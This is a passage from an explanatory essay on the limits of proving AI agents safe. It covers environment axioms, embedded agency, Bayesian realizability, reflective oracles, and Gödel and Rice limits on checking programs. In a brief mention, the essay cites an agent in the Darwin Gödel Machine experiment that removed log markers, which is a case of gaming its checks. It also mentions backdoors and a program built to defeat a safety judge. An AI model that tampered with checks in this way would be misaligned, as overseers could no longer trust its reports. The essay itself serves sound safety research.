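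Systems in which small errors grow like this are called chaotic. Jilk cites both chaos and the three-body problem as reasons why only limited prediction is possible. These are different difficulties. The three-body problem is that no general formula gives the paths of three bodies that attract each other, such as the Sun, the Earth and the Moon. Astronomers still predict eclipses centuries ahead by calculating those paths step by step. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but the errors take millions of years to become large. Whether chaos is a problem for a proof depends on how long the errors take to double compared with how far ahead the proof has to reach.

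This obstacle comes closer than most to being permanent, because the relevant fact about the present state is unknown and better instruments only postpone the problem. However, it rules out only exact predictions, which many requirements do not need. A double pendulum, which is two rods joined by a hinge, swings chaotically. If each rod is half a metre long, the tip can never be more than 1 m from the pivot. Someone standing 2 m from the pivot is therefore safe as long as the rods and hinges hold, even though nobody can say where the tip will be in a minute.

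An agent can also correct errors that it could not predict. Suppose that a robot balances a tall pole and that, without correction, the tip's deviation from upright doubles every second. Once a second, the robot measures the deviation and moves its hand to cancel what it measured. Let xₖ be the deviation in millimetres just before correction number k, and let eₖ be the measurement error, which is at most 1 mm either way. The robot measures xₖ + eₖ and cancels that amount, so −eₖ is left over. This doubles before the next correction:

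xₖ₊₁ = 2(xₖ − (xₖ + eₖ)) = −2eₖ.

After the first correction, the deviation therefore never exceeds 2 mm, whether the robot balances the pole for a minute or a year. This holds even though nobody could have predicted the pole's exact position half a minute ahead. If gusts of wind add at most w mm of deviation each second, the limit becomes 2 + w mm.

Feedback lets designers use bounds instead of exact knowledge, but those bounds are also axioms about the environment. The calculation assumes that the deviation doubles no faster than once a second, that the wind stays within w, and that the sensor works. If the sensor fails for ten seconds, an error of 1 mm can grow to about a metre.

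Feedback also works only while a correction is still possible. On the wet floor, sensors could have detected that the wheels were slipping, but the cart was already braking as hard as it could. Its program would have had to predict a slippery floor and brake earlier. More generally, Steunebrink and his co-authors argue in their AERA report that a controller which does not anticipate its environment will lag behind its target. To anticipate, the controller again needs laws for predicting what will happen next.

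### Exceptions that nobody can finish listing

The computer scientist John McCarthy wanted programs to represent common-sense knowledge as logical sentences and deduce from them what to do. He ran into difficulty with ordinary rules such as "a boat can be used to cross a river". McCarthy explains in *Circumscription* that a rowboat is useful only if it has oars and rowlocks, if none of them are broken, and if they fit each other. Adding more conditions would make the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone could still think of another. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem.

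He illustrates it with a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. You give the puzzle to someone, who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. You say that the puzzle mentions no bridge, and he replies that it doesn't rule one out either. You exclude bridges, so he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When you finally tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

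He is annoying, but his logic is correct. A theorem has to be true in every model of its axioms, and some models of the puzzle contain bridges and sea monsters. Most people never consider them because they assume nothing relevant exists beyond what the puzzle mentions and what common sense adds.

McCarthy turned this habit into a formal rule, which he called circumscription. The rule lets a program conclude that the only things preventing the boat from crossing are those implied by the facts it has. If the facts do not imply a leak or a missing oar, the program concludes that the boat is usable. If it then learns that the boat has a leak, it has to withdraw that conclusion, whereas in ordinary deduction, adding premises never invalidates a proof.

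An agent that reasons like this can act without a complete list of exceptions, but its conclusions are no longer guaranteed. McCarthy says that circumscription works like a rule of inference in a puzzle, because by convention a puzzle mentions everything that matters, but that at a real river it is only "a rule of conjecture". He also doubts that probabilities would solve the problem. People normally settle on the ordinary interpretation before they have thought of bridges or sea monsters, so they don't yet have a list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

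A better reply, for anyone who wants a proof, is that many exceptions affect the outcome in the same way, so an axiom can cover them without naming them. The cart touches the obstacle only if their positions meet, so anything that causes a collision, from oil to a sea monster, must change how the cart or the obstacle moves. Two axioms can therefore replace the endless list of exceptions. One is that the cart loses at least 4.2 m/s of speed every second from the moment the program gives the command to brake until the cart stops. The other is that the obstacle stays where it is. Under these axioms, the cart stops just in time.

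But they are true only if none of the exceptions is serious enough to break them. Train wheels can crush fallen leaves into a slippery film, so a braking distance measured in summer may be too short in autumn. Someone who had never heard of this would have no reason to distrust the summer figure. The qualification problem therefore gives only weak support to the claim that there are too many axioms to write, but much stronger support to the claim that nobody can confirm them, because confirming even a short axiom would require ruling out everything that might make it false.

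### Words that have to refer to things

Jilk considers a system with the rule "never kill a human". He assumes that it can recognise humans, and asks what "kill" would mean to it. Its designers could list weapons, poisons and other methods, but the list would never be complete, and a system that gained some reward from killing would find a method not on it. They could instead write "do not be the cause of a human's death", but then they would have to define "cause", which raises questions about responsibility and risk.

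An unlisted method is a more serious problem than an unlisted puddle. A puddle forms regardless of what the designers forgot, but an agent that searches for high rewards can end up using exactly the case they forgot, like the man who asked about the bridge. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent that removed the log markers did something like this.

The terms in an environment axiom have to refer to things, just as the terms in Jilk's requirement do. McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, compares a chess program that receives typed moves with a robot that plays on a physical board. For the program, the position is whatever the typed moves make it. The robot has to work out from camera images which piece stands on which square, and glare on the board can make it mistake a bishop for a pawn even if its reasoning about the game is perfect.

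The agent itself poses the same problem. Dickson imagines a DNA synthesiser that comes with a correct proof of its safety, and asks how a buyer could know that the machine they received matches the one the proof describes. A computer can check every line of the proof, but the buyer would still have to check the machine for manufacturing defects and hidden backdoors, possibly by taking it apart. A user cannot do that with a chatbot on a distant server.

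One way around the problem is to avoid terms that are hard to define. The robot that brakes when someone comes within 7 m could instead brake for any large object. Its designers would need a sensor that reliably detects such objects, but no definition of a human being or of killing. This wouldn't work for a nursing robot that has to lift patients out of bed, because it must touch people without hurting them.

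McCarthy suggests another way, because he thinks many ideas that have no exact definition in general become precise in a particular context. A child buying a lemon does not know everything that makes a fruit a lemon, but only needs to tell lemons from the other fruit in that shop. This is easier because there isn't a continuous range of fruits between lemons and oranges. A robot in a packing plant could use an equally crude test, as long as there are no limes on the conveyor belt.

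The difficulty of defining words supports two of the claims about missing axioms. A general definition of "kill" may be too long to write. A test that works in one plant is short, but its designers need to be sure that the objects in the plant will keep matching it.

### Environments built to fit their axioms

Engineers can build an environment to fit a set of axioms, rather than look for axioms that fit an existing one. A lift runs between rails, so "the car moves only up and down" describes it well. Doors keep people out of the shaft, and a load limit keeps the weight within the range the brakes are designed for. Engineers create these regularities by paying for steel and inspections.

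Computer chips are an even better example. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that standard logic suits a chip, with its "thermodynamically expensive crisp variable states", but is a poor fit for most other real environments. Voltages in a chip vary continuously, but its circuits keep pushing them back towards two values. In one classic family of chips, a circuit produces at most 0.4 volts to represent a 0, and the next circuit accepts anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. A disturbance of up to 0.4 volts therefore doesn't change the result, and the next circuit sends out a clean signal again. Because small errors disappear at each stage, unlike errors in the pole's position, which double every second, designers can reason about a chip as if it contained only zeros and ones.

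The rules of a board game with typed moves define the environment, so they cannot turn out to be false. Step 2 of the argument is therefore wrong for such a game, although the axioms may still be too hard to use, as in chess.

Jilk replies that limiting an agent's capabilities probably begs the question, since a limited agent is less likely to have general intelligence. But limiting an agent's environment is not the same as making it less intelligent. A chess program can play far better than any person even though its world has only 64 squares. The designers give up the freedom to use the agent elsewhere, so Steunebrink's worry about unforeseen environments still applies to any agent that has to leave the one its designers built.

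The table shows what designers have in five cases. The requirement matters as much as the environment, because it determines which axioms the proof needs.

| Environment and requirement | Are the axioms known? | Are they short enough to write? | Can anyone use them? | Can anyone confirm them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess with typed moves: never make an illegal move | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by definition |
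| Chess with typed moves: never lose | Yes | Yes | Not so far | Yes, by definition |
| Lift: never move with the doors open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by inspection, until something wears out |
| Robot among people: never be moving on contact | Yes, as bounds | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Chatbot: never mislead anyone | No | No | No | No |

The argument is strongest for the chatbot, because its designers don't know the laws that govern what people believe and have found no bound to use in their place. For the lift and the robot among people, the axioms are known, few enough to write down and possible to use. Step 2 is right about these two only if it means that nobody can be certain of the axioms, since a cable can corrode between two inspections and a sensor can miss a child behind a trolley.

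## Could an agent hold a complete description of a world that contains it?

Suppose that designers had written a true and complete set of environment axioms. They would still have to give these axioms to the agent, and an embedded agent is part of what the axioms describe. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to explain why this matters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen, affects only through a controller, and can hold entirely in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed screen or controller, is smaller than her world, is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else in it, and can think about herself and alter herself.

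Emmy may be too small to store a complete description of her world. A description that covers her own thoughts may also lead to a contradiction. More memory would help with the first problem but not the second.

### Counting states

Suppose a world consists of N bits, n of which make up the agent's memory. The world has 2ᴺ possible states and the memory has 2ⁿ. If N is greater than n, the agent cannot have a different record for every state of the world. On average, 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ states share each record.

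A delivery robot with two bits of memory cannot record whether each of three doors is open or locked, because the doors have eight possible combinations and the memory has only four possible states. The gap is far larger for real machines. A terabyte is about 8 × 10¹² bits, and a glass of water contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules, so a robot with a terabyte of memory would have about one bit for every trillion molecules in the glass.

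This argument assumes that the agent needs a separate record for every state the world could be in. A description of a single state can be much shorter. If a wall displays the first trillion digits of π, a list of the digits takes about 400 gigabytes, but a program that computes them fits on a page. A robot with very little memory could therefore hold a complete description of the wall.

Few states are this orderly. Fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ descriptions are more than ten bits shorter than N, so fewer than one state in a thousand has such a description. Nobody knows whether the real universe is one of the exceptions, with short laws and a simple beginning.

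Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, but it could work out the consequences only very roughly. They call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things one already believes. Chess players are in a similar position, since they know the rules but can't work out everything that follows from them. If the agent tried to simulate its building atom by atom, including the atoms of its own processor, the simulation would almost certainly fall behind events in the building.

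The agent may not need a complete description. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of one part of *Embedded Agency*, argues that it does, because an agent will act less than optimally unless its model matches the world part for part. The commenter infers this from Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem requires much less. It concerns the simplest of the best regulators, whose action depends only on the state of the system, and many states can call for the same action. For example, a thermostat only has to distinguish "too cold" from "warm enough".

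### A program that contains its own code

Demski and Garrabrant also argue that an agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent, and conclude that "An agent can't fit inside its own head." For an agent's code, however, there is a way around this. Consider the following instruction:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

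Anyone who obeys the instruction prints it again. The instruction uses the quoted words twice, so the quotation doesn't need to contain the whole instruction. Programs can use the same trick. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version, the recursion theorem: for any computable task that takes a program's code as input, some program performs the task on its own code. This is why a Gödel machine can start with axioms that describe its own software.

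But an agent's working memory, unlike its code, changes while the program runs. To predict its own behaviour, the agent also needs to know what is in that memory, including the part where it records the memory's contents. Making the record may therefore make it wrong, because writing "bit 7 is 0" may change bit 7.

### What an observer cannot tell from inside

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they evolve deterministically.

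In the classical case, the reasoning is short. Let s be the state of the whole system and R(s) the state of the part that is the observer. The argument needs two assumptions:

1. The observer is only a part of the system, so there are two different states s and s′ of the whole with R(s) = R(s′).
2. What the observer concludes at a given moment depends only on the observer's own state at that moment.

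The observer then reaches the same conclusion in s and s′, so it cannot tell them apart. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes the classical result to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole.

For an agent with a finite memory, this adds little to the counting argument. But many physical quantities vary continuously, and the counting argument doesn't work for them. A single real number can encode two others by alternating their digits, so an outside observer with one perfectly precise dial could record the positions of two other dials. If the observer's own dial is one of the two, the observer cannot record every combination, because each position of its dial can occur with many positions of the other.

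Suppose a robot has one bit of memory, which a sensor sets to record whether the only door in its world is open. If the sensor works, the bit matches the door, and the robot has a complete and true description of its world. If the sensor sticks, the bit can mean "open" while the door is closed. The robot is then in the same state as if the door were open, so it cannot detect the error. A second sensor would reveal many such failures, but both sensors could fail together, and the robot would again be unable to tell.

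Breuer's theorem therefore allows an agent to have true axioms about the world that contains it, but not to confirm all of them by looking at its own state, since that state would be the same in a world where one of them was false. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2005) reached the related conclusion that no observer can perfectly observe his own state.

### Predictions that make themselves false

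Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of a road that is still under construction. The construction team will see the map and build the road somewhere else, so any route he draws will be wrong, however much he knows about roads.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, shows that every physical predictor faces at least one question like this. Let U be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device consists of two functions on U, X and Y. X(u) is the device's complete setup in history u, including its program, its data and the question. Y(u) is its conclusion, +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no", and each answer occurs in at least one history.

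Let Γ be some quantity that depends on the history, such as tomorrow's temperature. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that

Y(u) = the correct answer to "Is Γ(u) equal to γ?" in every history u with X(u) = x.

Now let Γ be the device's own conclusion. One of the questions is then "Is your conclusion 'no'?" If the device concludes "yes", its conclusion is not "no", so it is wrong. If it concludes "no", the correct answer is "yes", so it is wrong again. Therefore, no setup can guarantee a correct answer.

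Wolpert turns this apparent word game into a question about the future. Suppose that the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, as in classical mechanics, and that the device gives its answer at noon. Let H be the set of all midnight states of the universe that evolve from noon states in which the display reads "yes". The device is asked whether the universe will be outside H at midnight. If it answers "yes", the universe will be inside H, and if it answers "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong.

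The device fails even if it has unlimited computing power or someone has programmed the correct answer into it. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that the limits would hold even if agents could send signals faster than light. These limits follow from the definition of a device, so they hold under any laws of physics.

Wolpert also proves that no two devices can infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose a red robot and a blue robot could each infer the other's conclusion. Then the red robot would have a setup in which its answer always equals the blue robot's, and the blue robot would have a setup in which its answer is always the opposite of the red robot's. Since these setups are compatible, both robots could be set up this way at once, but their answers would then have to be both equal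 and opposite, which is impossible.

These results are permanent, since no further measuring or computing would remove them. But they rule out only a device that is certain to answer every question correctly. Wolpert shows that for any given quantity, there is some device that infers it. He also notes that the limits often don't matter, because people want answers only to certain questions. For example, the question of whether the cart will stop before the obstacle is not about what the cart will predict.

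A prediction can also affect its subject and still come true. The map would have been accurate if the construction team had followed it. A robot that predicts its own route and then takes that route has made a correct prediction about a world that contains it.

### When the real world is not among the hypotheses

An agent that does not know which description of the world is correct can consider many at once. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h) and, after evidence e, changes it to

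P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e).

Many theorems about such agents assume realizability, the condition that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has a positive prior probability. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an embedded agent can meet this condition, because it may be unable to store even one hypothesis that is correct in every detail.

Even if every hypothesis the agent considers is false, it would still predict almost as well as the best of them. Suppose that it loses log₂(1/p) points whenever something happens to which it gave probability p. If its prior probability for a hypothesis is 1/8, its total loss will exceed that hypothesis's total loss by at most log₂ 8 = 3 points, however long it keeps predicting.

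Its beliefs can nevertheless go badly wrong. Suppose a caretaker tosses a fair coin every morning to decide whether to open the door. The robot considers only two hypotheses, that the door is open with probability 2/3 each day and that it is open with probability 1/3, and at first thinks them equally likely. Every open day doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and every locked day halves them. Once there have been ten more open days than locked ones, the robot gives odds of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, in favour of a false hypothesis. Because the coin is fair, locked days will eventually be ahead by ten too, and the robot will then be equally confident of the other false hypothesis. Its beliefs will keep swinging between the two in this way forever.

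Demski and Garrabrant mention this oscillation along with other failures. Without realizability, the agent's probabilities may be poorly calibrated, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may be wrong about what causes what.

### Why AIXI leaves itself out

Designers could make realizability more plausible by including far more hypotheses. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter did this in AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so shorter programs count for more. AIXI discards the programs that do not fit its observations so far, then takes the action with the highest expected reward according to the rest.

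No program can compute the predictions that AIXI uses. Suppose one could, and that the observations are single bits. Someone could then write an environment that runs this program at every step and outputs whichever bit the program gives the lower probability. This environment would itself be a program of some length ℓ, so AIXI would give its output a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ). But AIXI would also give each bit a probability of at most one half, and so give the first t bits together a probability of at most 2^(−t). These two bounds contradict each other when t is greater than ℓ.

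AIXI needs these predictions to choose its actions, and Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI itself as uncomputable. Its hypotheses include only computable environments, so they exclude any world that contains AIXI, including a game against a second AIXI. The agent can consider every computable world only because it is outside all of them, as Alexei is outside his game. The existing optimality results for its actions require realizability, although its guarantee for predictions does not.

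*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show that much smaller sets of hypotheses can have the same problem. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in that round by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best reply to any mixture of these strategies has the same form, so two Bayesian players will each have the other's real strategy among their hypotheses. Game theorists say that such beliefs contain a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider.

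Another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* thinks that such theories can never guide a real agent, because any procedure a real agent can run is just one of the strategies that the ideal agent compares. The commenter compares this to chess, where a strong player does not even approximately consult all possible players. Another person replies that a complete search of the possible moves in chess is also unachievable, but searching a few moves ahead and roughly evaluating the resulting positions still produces good play.

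The commenter answers that many different methods approach the same ideal, so the ideal cannot explain why one shortened version works better than another. This seems right. For example, several infinite series add up to π, but the first ten terms of one give 3.04, while the first ten terms of another give more than ten correct decimal places. AIXI shows what an agent could achieve with unlimited resources, but a designer choosing between two programs needs another theory.

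### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither finishes. If a program could predict its own output, it could then output something else, which would make the prediction wrong. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) presents a way to avoid both problems. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

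Each question names a program T and a number p, and asks whether T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle has to follow two rules:

- If T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If T outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is 0.

In every other case, it may answer at random.

A contrary program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were less than one half, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, and r would be 1. If r were greater than one half, the program would output 0 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 0, and r would be 0. Only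 r = ½ is consistent, so the oracle answers 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the program can't make it wrong.

Leike and colleagues consider all environments that programs with access to such an oracle can generate. A weighted mixture of all these environments is itself one of them. An agent can also use the oracle to act optimally in any of them. Suppose that it has two possible actions, whose values V₁ and V₂ lie between 0 and 1. It asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

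(V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2.

This is greater than one half if the first action is better and less than one half if the second is better, so the oracle has to give the right answer. If the actions are equally good, a random answer does no harm. A Bayesian agent of this type therefore runs on the same kind of machine as the environments it considers. Unlike AIXI, it can include itself in its hypotheses, which also cover worlds with several such agents.

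The agent needs the oracle, which no program can fully compute. Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate one. The program proposes answers to the first k questions, checks them by running the programs the questions are about for k steps, and backtracks if the answers break the rules. The answers eventually settle on those of a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell at any given time whether they have settled. Demski and Garrabrant object that agents based on these oracles still need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs. Reflective oracles solve the problem of self-reference, but they don't help an agent that is too small to hold a complete description of its world.

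Even with a grain of truth, an agent can act badly. Leike and colleagues describe two players who each repeatedly choose heads or tails. The first wins a round if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. The first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first could win every round by always playing heads too, but its prior makes it almost certain that any change of habit will bring zero reward forever, so it never tries one and never learns that this is false. The second player has a similar prior.

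Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes the agent try enough actions to learn. In any computable game, agents that do this become increasingly likely to play almost as well as they can against each other. But this theorem compares an agent only with the best it could do from its present situation. If a robot drives down the stairs as an experiment and can then no longer earn any reward, it still counts as optimal, because no strategy could now do better.

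### Universes instead of environments

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this line of work. It proves that the strategies of agents that use Thompson sampling are among those that other agents consider, even when the players do not know the game. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) centers on such self-prediction. In earlier theories, a hypothesis describes only the environment and takes the agent's actions as given. The paper replaces environments with universes, which describe the agent and its surroundings together. Its agents predict their own next actions the same way they predict their next observations. Reflective oracles again provide the grain of truth, and the hypotheses include every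 computable universe.

An agent like this can treat its own choice as evidence about other agents. Suppose two identical copies play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A conventional agent treats the other's choice as fixed, and defects because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does compares only the 3 points for cooperating with the 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because neither player's choice causes the other's.

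Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, their agents' predictions converge to the truth and each agent comes to act almost optimally according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Leike and colleagues consider such gaps unavoidable for agents that do not know their environment, since an agent cannot learn about parts it never interacts with.

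Like Emmy and unlike Alexei, the agents of Meulemans and colleagues can reason about themselves. But these idealized agents still exchange actions and observations with their surroundings through fixed channels, and they weigh more hypotheses than any physical memory could hold.

### Describing only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel take a different approach in infra-Bayesianism, which they introduced in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. Theirs can leave some of it open. Formally, a hypothesis is a set K of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the action a with the best worst case:

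maximize over a the minimum, over all P in K, of the expected utility of a under P.

The delivery robot from the earlier example delivers 10 parcels a day if it takes the long route. If it takes the shortcut, it delivers 14 when the door is open and 6 when it is locked. If p is the probability that the door is open, the expected number of parcels a day by the shortcut is 14p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 8p.

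If the robot knows only that p is between 0.6 and 0.9, the worst case for the shortcut is 6 + 8 × 0.6 = 10.8 parcels, so the robot takes the shortcut. If p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, the worst case is 8.4 parcels, and the robot takes the long route. A Bayesian robot that used the midpoint of this range, 0.6, would take the shortcut and expect 10.8 parcels, but it would deliver 8.4 on average if p were actually 0.3.

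A hypothesis can also be definite about some events and leave others completely open. If the robot knows the door is open every Monday but knows nothing about the other days, it can take the shortcut on Mondays and the long route otherwise. This guarantees 14 + 6 × 10 = 74 parcels a week, compared with 70 if it always takes the long route. The robot does not need a theory of the caretaker, who may be much more complicated than the robot.

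Learning from observations takes more care than in the ordinary Bayesian case. If the robot applied Bayes' rule to each distribution in K, it might abandon its original plan after an observation because the plan no longer had the best worst case. Kosoy and Appel's update rule therefore also keeps track of the utility the robot would have received if it had observed something else, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

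Infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability but does not remove it. The agent no longer needs a hypothesis that gets everything right, and a short hypothesis may fit into a small memory, but the real environment still has to be in one of the sets. A very wide set causes the same trouble as it did for the Gödel machine, because a robot that allows for every pattern of open and locked days cannot justify even a one-day trial of the shortcut. Kosoy and Appel's agents can avoid this by giving ordinary probabilities to several narrower sets, but somebody has to choose those sets. If the caretaker stays at home on a public holiday, the door will be locked on a Monday, and the robot will have no guarantee of its 74 parcels that week.

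## Do Gödel's theorem and undecidability rule out proofs about agents?

In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing discovered limits on proof and computation that apply even to a reasoner who knows every axiom and has unlimited time and memory. People who doubt that anyone can prove an agent safe often cite these limits alongside the lack of environment axioms, and Jilk argues from both in the same paper. The two problems are separate, because Gödel's theorem would still hold if the environment axioms were complete, and removing the limits of logic would not tell anyone more about the environment.

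### Sentences that a theory leaves open

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) applies to any consistent formal theory that covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers and has axioms that a program can list. The language of every such theory contains a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor disprove.

To construct such a sentence, Gödel numbered all sentences and proofs, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then wrote a sentence G that is equivalent to "G has no proof in this theory". If the theory proved G, G would be false. A theory that proves only truths therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true. Anyone can add G as an axiom, but there is then another sentence that the larger theory can neither prove nor disprove.

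Arithmetic also doesn't determine whether the cart's brakes slow it at 5 m/s², but only because arithmetic is not about brakes. We can find out by measuring the cart's deceleration.

Gödel's theorem does not imply that a sentence engineers care about, such as "the cart stops in time", can be neither proved nor disproved. The theorem also does not apply to some useful theories. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but not multiplication. A program can determine whether any sentence in it is true or false.

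The same is true of the real numbers, even with multiplication, as the logician Alfred Tarski proved. The whole numbers are among the reals, but no formula in the language of Tarski's theory defines the set of whole numbers, which Gödel's construction needs. The last step of the cart's proof, from x + u²/2b = 10 and b > 0 to x < 12, can be written as a sentence of this theory.

A proof about a robot that makes decisions repeatedly has to cover any number of rounds, so it needs the whole numbers again. Gödel's theorem then applies to the engineers' theory, and some of the theory's sentences can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Mitsch and colleagues still completed their proof by showing that an invariant holds at the start and that every round preserves it.

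### No single judge for all programs

Rice's theorem (1953) is about properties of what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can take every possible program as input and always answer correctly whether it has the property.

Suppose, for example, that a program could decide whether any given robot program ever sends the command "full speed". To find out whether a program M ever stops, we could write a robot program that runs M and then sends "full speed". Deciding whether the robot program sends that command would also decide whether M stops. But Turing proved that no program can decide, for every M, whether M stops.

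*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that runs a judge on its own code. The program misbehaves if the judge approves it and behaves well if the judge rejects it, so the judge is wrong either way.

Some programs are hard to judge even though they use no such trick. For example, a robot could test one even number per step, starting from 4, and drive into a wall if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved or refuted it, so nobody knows whether the robot would ever hit the wall.

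However, nobody who wanted a safe robot would write that program. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that judges all programs, but designers can still write a particular program so that it can be proved safe. Melo and colleagues stress that the undecidability concerns arbitrary AI systems. Designers can build an unlimited number of provably safe systems by starting with components they have proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety.

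A checker can also leave some cases undecided. If it approves an agent only when someone supplies a valid proof of safety, it will never approve an unsafe agent, as long as the axioms are true. But it will fail to approve some safe agents, and their designers then have to find a proof or simplify the design.

### Jilk's theorem and its repair

Jilk applies Rice's theorem to agents. In his formalism, an agent alternates between taking an action and receiving an observation. A standard of behaviour is a set of good histories of actions and observations. The agent's policy passes if, after every good history, its next action keeps the history good whatever the agent then observes. Jilk claims that if the standard is non-trivial (some histories are good and some are not) and "viable", no program can decide whether a policy passes.

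By viable he means that the empty history is good and that every good history h satisfies this condition:

for every observation x, there is an action y such that h followed by y and x is good.

This lets the choice of y depend on x, but the agent has to act before it observes x. Jilk's proof constructs a policy that passes, and for that he needs a stronger condition:

there is an action y such that, for every observation x, h followed by y and x is good.

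The difference matters in a game where an agent calls heads or tails before each coin toss, and a history is good if every call matched the toss that followed. Each result has a matching call, so the standard is viable in Jilk's sense. But no policy passes, because the coin can always land the other way. A program that outputs "no" for every policy is therefore always right, so whether a policy passes is decidable, and the theorem as Jilk states it is false.

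Two further assumptions repair it. One is that the last observation never affects whether a history is good, a condition Jilk defines but does not use in the theorem. The other is that the standard is decidable, meaning a program can determine whether any given history is good.

We can then write a program that passes. After a good history, it tries each possible action until it finds one that keeps the history good. Viability guarantees that such an action exists, and since the last observation makes no difference, the action is good whatever observation follows. We can also build a program that fails from any bad history. The empty history is good, so this history first turns bad at some step, and the program only has to take the bad action at that point. Since some programs pass and others fail, and passing depends only on what a program does, Rice's theorem applies.

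Without decidability, the passing policy might exist only as a mathematical function that no program computes. For example, no program would pass if the only good action at step n were "left" when the nth program stops and "right" when it doesn't. The right answer would then again always be "no".

The assumption about the last observation is stronger than necessary. If there are finitely many possible observations, it is enough that after every good history the agent has some action that is good whatever it observes next. For a robot that must never touch anyone while moving, whether such an action exists depends on the environment. If people can step out from behind a pillar at less than the robot's stopping distance, a moving robot may have no safe action left.

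The repaired theorem still allows proofs about individual agents. Jilk accepts this and mentions an agent that never acts as an easy case. He worries about the work involved, because designers would need a new proof after every code change, and a proof about an agent that learns would have to cover everything it might observe.

He suggests placing a small filter, which he calls a deontological governor, between the agent and its motors. The filter lets an action through if it meets the standard and otherwise substitutes one that does. Designers would only have to prove that the filter is correct, and the proof would still hold if the rest of the agent changed. The filter also needs the stronger condition, because no filter can determine the right call before the coin lands.

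It is harder to prove things about an agent that builds other agents. If building a bad agent counts as a bad action, judging that action means judging an arbitrary program, so the standard itself may be undecidable. Jilk considers requiring every successor to carry the same filter, which would limit the kinds of successors the agent could build. The agent could instead prove that a successor is good before building it. But if the successor also acts on proofs, the agent has to know whether it can trust those proofs.

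### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem (1955) applies to theories that include arithmetic. If such a theory proves that S is true whenever S has a proof in the theory, then it also proves S. So the theory can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only when it also proves the statement.

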